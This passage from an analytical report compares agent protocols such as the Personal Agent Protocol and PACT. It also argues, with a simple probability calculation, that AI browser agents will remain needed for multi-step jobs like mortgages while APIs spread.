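| Personal Agent Protocol | A file of permissions and ways to connect | Only if the company offers just web pages | Over 100 design partners, few in full use |

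The Personal Agent Protocol also doesn't fit all of Horizon's work, because it is for personal agents such as Muse, which act for one user. A hospital's agent that files requests for hundreds of patients acts for the hospital, and a lender's agent acts for the lender even when it has the borrower's permission. Sierra has another reason to promote the standard, because a personal agent that contacts a company may reach an agent that Sierra sold to that company.

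Other companies are promoting their own standards. Decagon, Sierra's rival, launched one called PACT on the same day to address the same question of customer consent, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). Google and Shopify have developed one for shopping, and OpenAI and Stripe another. Poppy.md, an independent website that tracks these standards, predicts that some will merge or disappear. A small company could sensibly wait to see which survive, and until it adopts one, agents will have to use its web pages.

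### Is browser use a stopgap?

One argument that APIs will make browser agents unnecessary comes from the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas. In PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, he describes how Meta's Muse can either browse a shop's pages, slowly and with errors, or get exact product data through Shopify. He expects that most website owners "will just outright block" agents that browse, so only interfaces made for agents will last.

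Amazon's response to Muse supports his prediction. But insurers and county offices have little advertising revenue to protect, so the prediction is more convincing for consumer shopping than for the business portals that Sierra's clients use.

Small websites may also get APIs sooner than their size suggests. A shop with two employees won't write its own MCP server, but it may run on Shopify, which can add one for every merchant at once. Many clinics, local governments and insurance brokers buy their software from a limited number of suppliers. If one supplier adds an API to a system that 300 counties use, and the counties install the update and turn the API on, agents could stop needing a browser for all 300.

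Long jobs will still need browsers for longer than these figures imply, because a single missing API can stop a job. Suppose a mortgage requires information from five outside organisations, and each has an 80% chance of offering a usable API. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five do is:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

So about two thirds of the mortgages would need a browser, a phone call or an employee at least once. Even if 95% of organisations had an API, 23% of the mortgages would involve at least one organisation without one. In practice the organisations' chances of having an API are not independent, since two county offices may use the same software. Browser use will still fall more slowly for whole jobs than for single steps.

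Owners' opposition to agents is a weaker reason to expect browser use to last. An owner who won't build an API because it dislikes agents can also block them or, as the cases against Power and Perplexity show, go to court. Browser agents are most likely to last on sites whose owners accept them but lack the time or money to build an API.

That is a problem for a company that builds automations one website at a time. In the earlier example, an automation had to handle 15,000 cases to pay for itself. If an API replaces it after 18 months, it has to handle 10,000 cases a year. Only large portals have that many, and they are also the most likely to get an API soon. A browser agent that can use an unfamiliar portal with little preparation would avoid most of the cost of building each automation, which would make small websites worth serving too.
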